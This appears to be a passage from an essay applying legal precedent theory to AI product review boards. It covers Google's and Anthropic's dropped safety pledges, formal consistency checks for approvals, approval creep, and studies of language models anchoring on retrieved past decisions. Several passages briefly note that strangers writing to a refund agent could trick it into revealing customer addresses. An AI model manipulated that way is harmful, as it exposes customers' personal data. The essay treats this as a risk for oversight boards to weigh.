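**Google's weapons pledge.** Google adopted its AI Principles after employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed that list in February 2025. In a blog post, executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that serves goals such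 as national security. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they don't rule out weapons.

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch said the change showed that voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

**Anthropic's pause commitment.** Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 in February 2026, with the board's unanimous approval. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less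 safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

Karnofsky gives more weight to flaws in the old design. He sees no plausible way to protect a model from state-backed hackers in the time available, short of a years-long pause or something with a similar effect. He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks pausing in that situation would look like raising a false alarm.

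Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on when deciding whether to support it or work there. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The old policy had an escape clause in case another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards. But according to Mowshowitz, that clause read as a last resort, while the new policy lets Anthropic cross a dangerous threshold first. In a second post, he objects that the company now promises only to make a strong argument for safety, and judges for itself whether the argument is strong.

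Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks Anthropic should have kept the commitment simply because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it, but thinks people should still hold the company accountable for the broken promise. Two GovAI researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, because they think openness about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will keep. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new public reports that came with them.

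The reversals look rather different when set against the five questions:

| Question | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Was the promise a mistake from the start? | Manyika and Hassabis argued mainly that the world had changed. | Yes, according to Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea. |
| Were there good reasons for it? | Yes. Employees had raised a serious moral objection to building weapons. | Partly. It pushed the company to improve its safeguards, but its later goals weren't achievable. |
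| Could people apply it? | Fairly easily for weapons, less easily for technology with civilian and military uses. | Often not, because tests left models in the grey zone. |
| What had changed? | Competition had grown, and OpenAI and Meta had loosened their limits on military use in 2024. | Less than one might think. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". |
| Who had relied on it? | Employees who stayed or joined because of the pledge. | Employees, supporters and critics who had treated it as a promise to pause. |

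Anthropic argues more convincingly than Google that its old rule was wrong, and it probably also owes more to the people who relied on that rule. Google's argument is weaker. Wanting to help democratic governments with national security is a reason to allow work on cyber defense or logistics, but Google could have allowed that work and kept its ban on weapons. A court in the same position might have distinguished those cases and left the old ruling in place.

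Mowshowitz, one of the critics, expected Anthropic to find an excuse to proceed almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit his mistake publicly if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where its policy doesn't require it, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he treats a developer's willingness to hold a model back as one factor in how dangerous AI will be. The pause is good evidence that a company can hold back without a binding rule. It isn't yet clear how long the pause will last, or whether Anthropic would do the same if a competitor were well ahead.

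### A procedure for overruling

Any board member should be able to temporarily suspend a product that seems to be causing harm, without anyone first having to decide whether the old approval was wrong.

**2. The appeal panel should decide.** Anyone may propose overruling a precedent, but only the appeal panel may do it. Members whose product would benefit should not vote. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The same two people make the final decision on most releases, so the board's approval is the main check on them.

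**3. Timing.** The panel should not overrule a refusal while a team is waiting to launch a product that the refusal would block, unless the delay would be dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, and it put the standard into effect the same month. It said the relevant threats didn't depend much on such insiders. That explanation may be sound, but the timing made it harder to believe.

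**4. Write a new record.** The panel should identify the old decision, answer the five questions, and state the new deciding reason, any dissent and the date the change takes effect. If it drops several requirements at once, it should explain each removal. In its change log, Anthropic describes most of its smaller revisions point by point, but it calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere. GovAI noticed that Anthropic gave no reason in the new policy for removing nuclear and radiological risks.

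**5. Find everything that depended on the old decision.** Courts generally leave finished cases closed after overruling a precedent, but the board has to revisit earlier approvals because the approved products are still running. Each approval record should have a "relied on" field that lists the precedents behind it. If the panel overruled AR-014, a search of that field would find every agent that the board had approved because staff could undo its payments.

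The direction of the change determines what happens next:

- *The panel overrules an approval.* The board must reopen the original approval and every later one that needed it, starting with the products that could do the most damage. If a later approval has a second reason that is sufficient by itself, the board only needs to check that reason. Refusals that distinguished the old approval can stand.
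- *The panel overrules a refusal.* Nothing dangerous is running because of it, so the board doesn't have to reopen anything. It should tell the teams it turned down that they may apply again, and announce the change to everyone else, since some teams may never have applied because they expected a refusal.
- *The panel changes the meaning of a word in the policy.* The "relied on" field won't find these cases. Someone has to search the "policy" field for every approval that used the old reading, such as the bank's belief that a clerk's check took a letter outside "automated financial advice".

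**6. The board should set a deadline for each reopened case.** Until then, it can let the product run, add a safeguard or suspend it, depending on how much harm the product could do. For the shop's refund agents, staff could approve each payment by hand for a few weeks. The overruling record should list the reopened cases and stay open until each has a new decision.

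## Checking a new decision against earlier ones, step by step

Before a board can distinguish or overrule an earlier decision, it has to notice that the new one conflicts with it. Someone can reread twenty records before each meeting, but with two thousand, the board needs a test that a clerk or a short program can run. The philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon have developed such tests for courts, based on Lamond's theory of precedent.

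### A case in four parts

The tests reduce a case to the factors for approval, the factors against, the outcome and the deciding reason. The deciding reason must consist of factors that were present in the case and favored the outcome, so a board can't approve a tool because of a safeguard the tool doesn't have.

AR-014, the online shop's approval of an agent that issues small refunds, looks like this:

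- *For:* refunds are reversible, and the system logs every action.
- *Against:* the agent reads personal data.
- *Outcome:* approved.
- *Deciding reason:* refunds are reversible.

The check leaves out the $50 limit, the web form and the test results. Leaving them out makes the check quick but also causes most of its faults.

The board approved AR-014 on condition that staff check the refunds every day. If the board also left this condition out of the comparison, an agent that nobody watched would look like the same case. The board should therefore turn each important condition into a factor against approval that applies whenever the condition is missing. Here the factor is "no human check", which AR-014 doesn't have.

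### The result model

The *result model* does not use the deciding reason. If the board approved an earlier case, it must also approve any new case that is at least as strong for approval, meaning one with all the earlier case's factors for approval and no additional factors against. If the board refused the earlier case, it must also refuse any new case with all the earlier case's factors against approval and no additional factors for it.

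Suppose a team proposes a refund agent that sees only the order number and the amount, and no personal data. Its refunds are reversible, and the system logs everything. It is a stronger candidate than the agent in AR-014, so the board must approve it.

However, few new cases are stronger in every respect. Suppose the next request, AR-017, is for an agent that serves the shop's wholesale customers. Its refunds are reversible and it reads personal data, but the system that runs it keeps no complete log. A complete log was one of the factors that favored AR-014, so without one the result model does not determine the decision, and the board may approve or refuse.

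### The reason model

The *reason model* gives an answer for AR-017 because it uses the deciding reason. In AR-014 the board thought that reversibility was enough to justify approval even though the agent read personal data. It therefore ranked reversibility above personal data:

{personal data} < {reversible}

A decision ranks its deciding reason, and any larger set of favorable factors that includes it, above every set of opposing factors present in the case. A new decision contradicts the record if it reverses one of these rankings, so that adding it would make the record contain both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* for some sets *U* and *V*.

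The only factor against AR-017 is personal data. If the board refused on that ground, it would rank personal data above reversibility, which is the opposite of the ranking in AR-014. The board must therefore either approve AR-017 or ask the appeal panel to overrule AR-014. The missing log makes no difference, because the log was not part of the deciding reason.

Suppose that AR-021 is a request for an agent that handles refunds by email. It resembles the wholesale agent, but anyone can write to it, including people trying to trick it. "Messages from strangers" is a new factor against approval. AR-014 doesn't rank this factor, so the board may either approve because refunds are reversible or refuse because strangers can write to the agent. The board still can't refuse because of personal data alone.

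*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) illustrates this limit with an airline that bars a passenger's pet crocodile. A court rules that this was not discrimination, because the animal was a safety risk even though it was on a leash or in a cage. Another passenger then wants to bring a dog that is also a risk and restrained. The second court can't use the restraint as its reason to rule for the dog's owner, since the first court gave restraint less weight than safety. It can rule for the owner if the dog is an assistance animal, because the crocodile wasn't one.

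| Request | For | Against | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that sees only order numbers | Reversible, logged | None | Approve | Approve |
| AR-017, wholesale | Reversible | Personal data | No answer | Approve |
| AR-021, email | Reversible | Personal data, strangers' messages | No answer | Either |

The reason model also allows for risks that are worse in combination. Suppose the board had approved one agent despite its access to personal data and another despite its exposure to strangers' messages, both times because refunds were reversible. The board could still refuse an agent with both risks, as long as it cited both risks. Refusing would be sensible, because a stranger can trick an agent into revealing an address only if the agent can read addresses.

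To check a proposed refusal against a record without contradictions, a clerk can follow these steps:

1. List the new case's factors before the board discusses the outcome.
2. Find every earlier approval whose deciding reason is also present in the new case.
3. For each one, see whether the reason for refusing includes a factor against approval that the earlier case lacked.
4. If it doesn't, the refusal contradicts that approval. The board can look for a better reason, approve, or go to the appeal panel.

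To check a proposed approval, swap "approval" and "refusal" throughout.

### Missing factors

A board member who dislikes AR-017 might object that "no complete log" is a factor against approval. AR-017 would then have a risk that AR-014 lacked, and the board could refuse it. The decision would depend on whether someone had written "logged" in one column or "not logged" in the other.

Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* examines this difference between an absent factor and a negated one. Mullins notes that in a trade secrets dispute, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant. Missing information adds a further complication, because if nobody wrote down whether an animal was on a leash, a later court can't assume that it was loose.

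The answer is fairly clear for the shop, because the majority in AR-014 would have accepted a less complete log. In general, a board should decide in advance whether each factor's absence is neutral or counts the other way. The form should also allow "unknown".

### Rewriting the old reason

The same member could instead claim that AR-014 rested on both reversibility and the log. AR-014 would then no longer cover AR-017, which has no complete log. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*, and courts do it. English law once held employees, not their employer, liable for injuries they caused to fellow employees. The House of Lords avoided applying this doctrine by reading the old cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

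The consistency check can't detect when someone narrows an old reason, because narrowing never changes the old outcome or creates a contradiction. Mullins proves that if later courts may narrow reasons freely, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, and the earlier court's reason no longer matters. He proposes treating reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling. At the shop, that would mean only the appeal panel may reword a deciding reason.

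A board can also weaken a precedent when it first writes the reason, because a reason with more factors covers fewer later cases. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) explains that the result model is the reason model with every favorable factor included in the reason. AR-014's reason has only one factor, so it covers many later cases.

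### How consistent approvals creep

*Creep* is a large change in what a board approves, made through small steps that each looked consistent with the last. Suppose the board approves the email agent in AR-021 because refunds are reversible. A few months later, in AR-027, the support team wants to use the agent in a department where nobody checks refunds daily. The payment company now lets the shop recall any refund within 60 days, so refunds still count as reversible, and the board approves again for the same reason.

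Neither approval contradicts the record of past decisions. But in September the board decided only that reversibility outweighed personal data. With these approvals, it now outweighs personal data, strangers' messages and the lack of a human check combined.

| Approval | Factors against | Risks added since the previous approval | Risks added since AR-014 | Combinations of risks the board must now accept |
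|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-014 | Personal data | – | 0 | 2 |
| AR-021 | Personal data, strangers' messages | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| AR-027 | Personal data, strangers' messages, no human check | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The last column counts the combinations of risks that the board must approve from then on if refunds are reversible. Approving a case with *k* risks settles every case with all, some or none of those risks. That makes 2*ᵏ* combinations, so each additional risk doubles the number. The board was free to refuse AR-021 and AR-027 when they arrived, but it can't now refuse an identical agent without overruling its own decisions.

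The check would also have let the board go straight from AR-014 to AR-027. Small steps matter because they affect how people judge a request. If the support team had asked in September for an unwatched agent that takes messages from strangers and reads customers' addresses, Holm and Adeyemi would probably have said no. When AR-027 arrives, they compare it with AR-021 and see only one difference. A team that wants a large change therefore has a reason to ask for it in pieces.

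The meaning of "reversible" has also shifted. In AR-014 staff looked at every refund and cancelled the bad ones. In AR-027 they could cancel a bad refund if they happened to notice it. Endicott, Kristjánsson and Lewis (2023), in *Philosophical Foundations of Precedent*, point out that later decisions can radically change a precedent's effect by interpreting or misinterpreting it. Their book includes Adam Rigoni's chapter *Precedent and Legal Creep: A Cause for Concern?* Such creep is a concern for AI approvals because products approved at every stage may still be running, and the most recently approved may carry risks that no board would have accepted at the start.

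The simplest remedy is to compare each new case with both the first and the latest case that used the same deciding reason. AR-027 adds two risks to those in AR-014, the first case that used its reason. When a case adds two or more risks, the shop could require the board to set the precedents aside and explain why the reason is enough for all the risks together. The threshold of two is arbitrary, and one severe risk can matter more than three mild ones, so a severe risk should trigger the same review by itself. The clerk should also count lost safeguards, such as the missing log.

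The board can also ask for a new safeguard whenever it accepts a new risk, and include that safeguard in the deciding reason. If the board had approved AR-021 because refunds are reversible *and* the agent can send an address only to the email account on the order, the approval would not cover an agent without that restriction. This slows creep but makes each precedent less useful to the next team.

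A board can also become stricter with each refusal. It might keep refusing tools because they read personal data, even as teams add more safeguards, until no safeguard could outweigh that objection. The same gradual shift can happen when reviewers judge each new AI model by comparing it with the one before.

### When the record already contradicts itself

Suppose that, before any of the later approvals, a new member finds AR-006 in an old folder. It records the board's refusal in March of an agent that gave customers store credit. Staff could reverse the credit, and there was no complete log. The board refused because the agent read personal data. So the board ranked personal data above reversibility in AR-006 but did the opposite in AR-014.

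The ordinary reason model permits only decisions that leave the record free of contradictions, so it permits none when the record already contains one. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a weaker rule suggested by Horty, which permits any decision that adds no new contradictions. She proves that under this rule at least one decision is always permitted, and the record never requires both outcomes at once.

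To apply the rule, a reviewer looks for two kinds of earlier case:

- A *defeater* had the opposite outcome. Its deciding reason is present in the new case, and the reason proposed for the new decision was present in it.
- A *supporter* had the same outcome. Its deciding reason is part of the one proposed now, and it already contained every opposing factor in the new case.

The board may not make a decision that has a defeater and no supporter.

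If only AR-006 and AR-014 are on file and the board wants to approve the email agent because refunds are reversible, AR-006 is a defeater. AR-014 isn't a supporter, because its agent didn't take messages from strangers. So the board has to refuse, though it could have decided either way before anyone found AR-006. This makes sense because the email agent is riskier than the one approved in AR-014 and no safer than the one refused in AR-006.

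For the wholesale agent, AR-017, approval and refusal each have one defeater and one supporter, so the board may choose either. Canavotto suggests preferring the decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. The two decisions tie on this test, but a second approval like AR-014 would make it favor approval.

Counting past decisions makes some sense for courts, where each decision usually takes real work. It is riskier at a company whose reviewing model approves hundreds of similar tools a month, because hundreds of later approvals would soon support an early mistake. The company could count approvals as a single approval if they all relied on the same earlier case.

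With ten possible factors on each side, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, pairs of opposing reasons to compare. Canavotto's shortcut requires little computation because the number of comparisons depends on the number of earlier cases instead. To test an approval against 300 earlier approvals and 100 refusals, a program needs at most 100 + 2 × 300 = 700 comparisons.

Courts also consider who made each decision and when. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) first set aside cases that were overruled or decided in ignorance of a binding precedent, then consider the court's rank and the decision's date. Their later paper, *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), describes the usual principle as favoring the more recent decision of the higher court. Under its approach, two cases from the same day or week can count as simultaneous, since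 the second court had no chance to read the first one's reasons.

At the shop, the same board decided both cases, and AR-014 is newer. But the board didn't know about AR-006 when it decided AR-014, so AR-014 doesn't count and the older refusal governs. To apply this rule, a later reviewer has to know which precedents the board had in front of it, so the clerk should save the results of each precedent search with the record.

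A rule of always following the newest decision would be dangerous by itself, because any drift in the board's standards would immediately become the new standard. These rules are best used as a stopgap until the appeal panel can overrule one of the two cases. The panel should first check that the contradiction is real. Rigoni discusses allowing more than one interpretation of a precedent, partly to deal with inconsistent precedents. The store credit in AR-006 may have been reversible only until the customer spent it, in which case the two decisions never conflicted.

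### Choosing the factors

Someone has to decide which facts count as factors, and that choice can determine the outcome before the check begins. The shop's telephone agent has reversible refunds, a full log and access to personal data, like the agent in AR-014, so under both models the board must approve it. But the board had a good reason to refuse, because the agent can't tell who is calling. Neither model includes this reason, since "caller's identity unknown" isn't on the list of factors.

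The board can add a new factor, but a board that wants to avoid following a precedent can always find one to add. Two rules make this harder. The board should define a new factor in general terms, so that it will count in later cases too, and someone should go back through the old records and mark whether it was present. This is easy for AR-014, because the record mentions that customers had logged in. For other records, someone may have to check the original request and evidence.

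The factors can also be too narrow or too broad. If "refunds on a web form" and "refunds by email" are separate factors, hardly any old case will apply to a new one. If the only factor against approval is "risky", almost every case will look the same. One solution is to use two levels. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, by Canavotto and Horty, models decisions that go step by step from basic facts to intermediate factors and then to an outcome, with precedents at each step. At the shop, "staff can cancel a refund for three days" and "staff check every day" would be basic facts, and "reversible" would be an intermediate factor. In AR-027, the board would have had to decide openly whether a refund is reversible if nobody is checking.

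Two people should separately list the factors for a sample of cases, without knowing the outcomes. If they often disagree, the result of the check will depend mostly on who listed the factors.

### Matters of degree

A factor is either present or absent, but a refund can be $5 or $5,000. A board can use bands, such as "over $100", which treat $1 and $99 as the same and $99 and $101 as different. Or it can record the amount and treat an approval at $50 as covering anything up to $50, other things being equal. An agent that pays up to $80 but makes half as many mistakes as the one in AR-014 is worse in one way and better in another, so AR-014 doesn't determine whether to approve it.

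Horty and Rigoni have extended the reason model to such scales. Prakken criticizes their versions and proposes one that is less expressive but, he argues, easier to apply. A small board would probably do better with bands and a note of the exact figure, since members have to understand the check to trust it.

Numbers drift even more easily than factors. If ten teams in a row each ask for a limit 20% higher than the last, the limit rises from $50 to about $310, and no factor changes unless the limit crosses the edge of a band. The board should therefore compare each figure with the one in AR-014, as it does with added risks.

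### Risks that aren't on the list

The most serious limit is that neither model can flag a new kind of risk. Suppose a team requests a refund agent that can hire other companies' agents to do part of its work. No earlier case involved this, so no factor describes it. If everything else matches AR-014, both models will require the request to be approved, because an unlisted risk has the same effect as no risk.

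The form should therefore include a question to be answered before the check starts: "Does this product do anything that none of our factors describes?" A reviewer who knows the product well should answer it, since the requesting team has an obvious interest in saying no. If the answer is yes, the board should decide the case without relying on the check, and then add a factor for next time.

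## Showing past cases to human and AI reviewers

The consistency check works only on earlier cases that a clerk or program has already found. A board member or reviewing model then has to read those cases and decide. In experiments, people sometimes ignored the cases they were shown, and language models sometimes departed from a case they were supposed to follow.

### Finding the relevant cases

*Keyword search* ranks old records by the words they share with the new request and gives rare words more weight. It takes little computing power, and anyone can see why a record came up. But it misses records that describe the same thing in different words. The online shop's early refusal, AR-006, was about store credit, so a clerk who searched for "refund" could easily have missed it.

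*Search by meaning* uses a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the new request. It would probably connect "store credit" with "refund". Its weakness is that a single sentence can matter a great deal to a reviewer but hardly change the embedding, because closeness depends on what a text is mostly about. For example, AR-021 and AR-027 describe nearly the same email agent, except that in AR-027 nobody checks the refunds daily.

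*Search by factor* returns every case listed under a factor, such as reversible refunds, whatever words the record uses. It misses cases where somebody forgot to list the factor, and risks that had no name yet, such as the telephone agent's inability to tell who is calling. Language models could list some of the factors. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Gray and colleagues in which two models accurately identified the key legal factors in court opinions on searches and seizures.

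A search can also return too few cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) searched by meaning and calculated how well a perfect reader could do with the results. When the search returned only a few cases, sometimes none of them had the right outcome, so even a perfect reader would have been wrong. Accuracy stopped improving at about three cases for one group of decisions and at about five for another, and it was still rising at ten for a third.

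The shop could run all three searches and merge the results. To find out what the searches miss, two people could go through the archive by hand for twenty requests, list the cases a reviewer should see, and count how many of those the searches return.

### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang wanted to know whether past cases guide a decision better than written rules when a community's standards are partly unwritten. Their method has three steps:

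1. *Retrieve.* A program finds the 15 past cases closest in meaning to the new one.
2. *Select.* A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as not applying.
3. *Decide.* A program adopts the most common outcome among the selected cases. If there is a tie, the closest case settles it.

The tests covered five groups. Three were Reddit communities, where the task was to keep or remove a comment and the right answer was what the moderators had done. The other two were groups of people who had rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the group's average rating. For comparison, other participants worked from the community's published rules or the rating guidelines. The table gives the gain in accuracy over written rules, in percentage points.

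| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had often seen toxic posts but had not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had often seen toxic posts and had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but the human experiment had only 95 participants, and the result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2023.

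The third step turned out to be essential. After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own final decision, which didn't have to match the cases they had selected. In the four groups with significant gains, these free decisions were no more accurate than decisions based on rules, as far as Chen and Zhang could detect. People were apparently good at recognizing which cases applied, and then didn't follow them. (In r/AmItheAsshole it was the other way around. Free decisions beat the rules by 20 points, and binding ones didn't.)

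A review board that only puts old cases in its meeting papers is using the weaker version. But the board shouldn't simply copy the stronger version. The program counts the outcomes of past cases but not the reasons for them, so ten careless approvals would outweigh one well-argued refusal. Chen and Zhang also measured only consistency with a group's decisions, so their method would have reproduced any mistakes the moderators had made.

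### Swapping outcomes and facts

Chen and Zhang had GPT-4 Turbo judge each past case in a separate prompt because they could not fit all the cases into one. Current models can read many cases at once along with the policy, and a company would probably set up a reviewing model that way today. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup on refund, warranty and claim requests.

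They paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Best Buy and the US tax agency, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some of four trial runs and denied in others. For each of these close calls, they wrote near-copies, changing a few details so that the facts clearly called for approval in some and denial in others. Then they showed a model the request with three near-copies and changed one thing at a time.

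In one request, a guest wants money back from Airbnb because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs when given no past cases. Yao and colleagues then gave it three weaker claims as past cases, such as one from a guest whose shower head sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek never approved the hot water request when those claims were marked as denied, and always approved it when they were marked as approved.

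Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek's approval rates were:

| Outcome recorded on the three past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Without past cases, the approval rate was 51.5%. Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised that rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points. This is a form of *anchoring*, in which a decider's answer shifts toward one they have just seen.

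The facts had the opposite effect. When no outcomes were shown, DeepSeek approved fewer requests next to strong claims than next to weak ones. A guest who got ten minutes of hot water seems only slightly inconvenienced next to one who had no running water. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may use the strong claims to work out what the new request lacks, or that the strong claims may raise its standard, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

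When the recorded outcomes are correct, the two effects largely cancel. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests shown next to correctly approved cases and 32.1% of those shown next to correctly denied ones, a difference of about eight points. When the outcomes are wrong, the effects add up. DeepSeek approved 76.7% of requests shown next to weak claims marked as approved, and 6.4% of those shown next to strong claims marked as denied. A few wrong precedents therefore swayed this model far more than a few correct ones did.

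Yao and colleagues repeated the swaps with six other models. The table shows the change in approvals, in percentage points.

| Model | Outcomes changed from "deny" to "approve" | Strong claims instead of weak ones, no outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4 (not detected) | −19.0 |
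| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8 (not detected) | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1 (not detected) | −27.2 |

On average, the largest models didn't follow the recorded outcomes. With a second set of near-copies, which differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call, Sol's decisions moved slightly away from the recorded outcomes. But an average near zero can hide changes in both directions. With that second set, Opus approved 11 requests more often and 20 less often when the recorded outcomes were "approve".

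All seven models reacted to the facts of the old cases, so a company can't make those cases harmless by hiding their outcomes.

Telling the model to ignore the outcomes doesn't remove their effect either. Yao and colleagues added a sentence warning DeepSeek that past decisions might contain mistakes and telling it to decide by the written criteria. The effect of the outcomes fell from 39.0 points to 21.8. A blunter instruction not to rely on recorded decisions lowered it only to 29.1.

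The effect of recorded outcomes depended on how similar the cases were. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request from the one under review, under the same policy, the outcomes had an effect of 6.3 points, too small to detect reliably, but the facts of those cases still moved approvals by 16.7 points in the opposite direction. Showing a reviewer loosely related cases can therefore skew the reviewer's decisions.

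Yao and colleagues picked requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, so the other models may have found them easier. The researchers also wrote the requests and past cases with an AI assistant, so results could differ with a real archive.

### Wrong outcomes in the archive

An archive can hold a wrong outcome because the board made a mistake, somebody typed "approved" instead of "refused", or the appeal panel overruled the decision and nobody updated the record. To measure how much such errors affect new decisions, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a database, used a keyword search to pick three for each request, and reversed every recorded outcome. DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points toward the wrong outcomes. The shift was still 15.6 points when the database held no near-copies of the request. Yao and colleagues detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

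Real archives are rarely wrong throughout. Suppose that 5% of the shop's outcomes are wrong and a search returns three cases. If the errors are independent, there is about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one case is wrong, and under a 1% chance that most are. But errors are probably not independent. If the board misunderstood a vendor's test, it may have approved five similar products because of that test, and a search for a sixth will return those five.

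If the company also stores the reviewing model's own decisions, one wrong outcome can lead to another, which then appears in later searches. Yao and colleagues tested only a single round, so nobody knows how quickly these errors would build up.

Correctly recorded cases also made the models' decisions worse. Three people who didn't know the intended answers judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone, and settled on "approve" or "deny" for 39 of them. Without past cases, Sol matched their answer 94.9% of the time. When the search added correctly recorded cases, Sol's agreement fell by 15.4 percentage points and Opus's fell by 19.7. Oddly, Opus did better when the recorded outcomes were wrong than when they were correct.

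Chen and Zhang found that past cases helped, while Yao and colleagues found that they could hurt. Much of the difference is probably due to how each study defined the right answer. On Reddit, the right answer depended on unwritten habits that a newcomer could learn only from past decisions. In the refund experiment, the people who supplied the right answers judged each request from the policy alone, so past cases could add little and could easily lead a model away from the policy. A board should therefore expect past cases to help most where its policy leaves a question open and earlier reviewers have settled it, and to be mostly a distraction where the policy already answers the question.

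### What judges do with a precedent

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant had helped an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether his help had to be specifically directed at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that favored upholding his conviction, and others received one that favored reversing it. Some also read that he was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, while others read that he had publicly ridiculed the court.

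The precedent had no detectable effect on the 31 judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

The precedent was weak, the judges were free to reject it, and the sample of 31 judges was small. But a later experiment, *Judges in the Lab*, used much the same case with 299 judges from seven countries and barely detected an effect of precedent. When Spamann and Klöhn gave their case to 91 law students, the students followed the precedent more than the judges had and cared less about the defendant's character.

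Review board members can sympathize with a well-liked team that has worked on a product for a year, much as judges can sympathize with a defendant. If board members resemble these judges, the team's reputation could affect the vote without appearing in the approval record.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the war crimes case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 25 times in each of the four versions. Much like the students, GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character did not affect its decisions. When the precedent favored conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while most judges reversed it. The pattern mostly held for newer models, though several were affected by the defendant's character, one of them in the opposite direction.

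In their later study of GPT-5, Posner and Saran used a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had tried on 61 federal judges. Two friends have a car accident outside their home state, and the judge must decide which state's law sets the limit on damages. Half of the versions required the court to use the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a clear rule. The other half required the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a looser standard. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time.

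The gap may be smaller than it looks. Posner and Saran think the looser standard allows more than one answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate. The judges also seem to have disliked the limit on damages, which would have cost a badly injured woman $500,000. They applied the limit in 31% of cases, while the experimenters' reading of the law called for it in 46%.

An older model, GPT-4.1, scored 50% because it always followed the looser standard and never the clear rule. It seems to have applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the court's instructions. A test that used only the looser standard would have given it a perfect score.

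Following the law is a different skill from following a past case. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in about 50,000 decisions, and found that precedents affected the people but had little effect on the models. One of those models, GPT-4o, had followed the precedent in the war crimes case. A company can't predict how its reviewing model will treat past cases from how that model behaved in someone else's experiment.

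### Unstable readings

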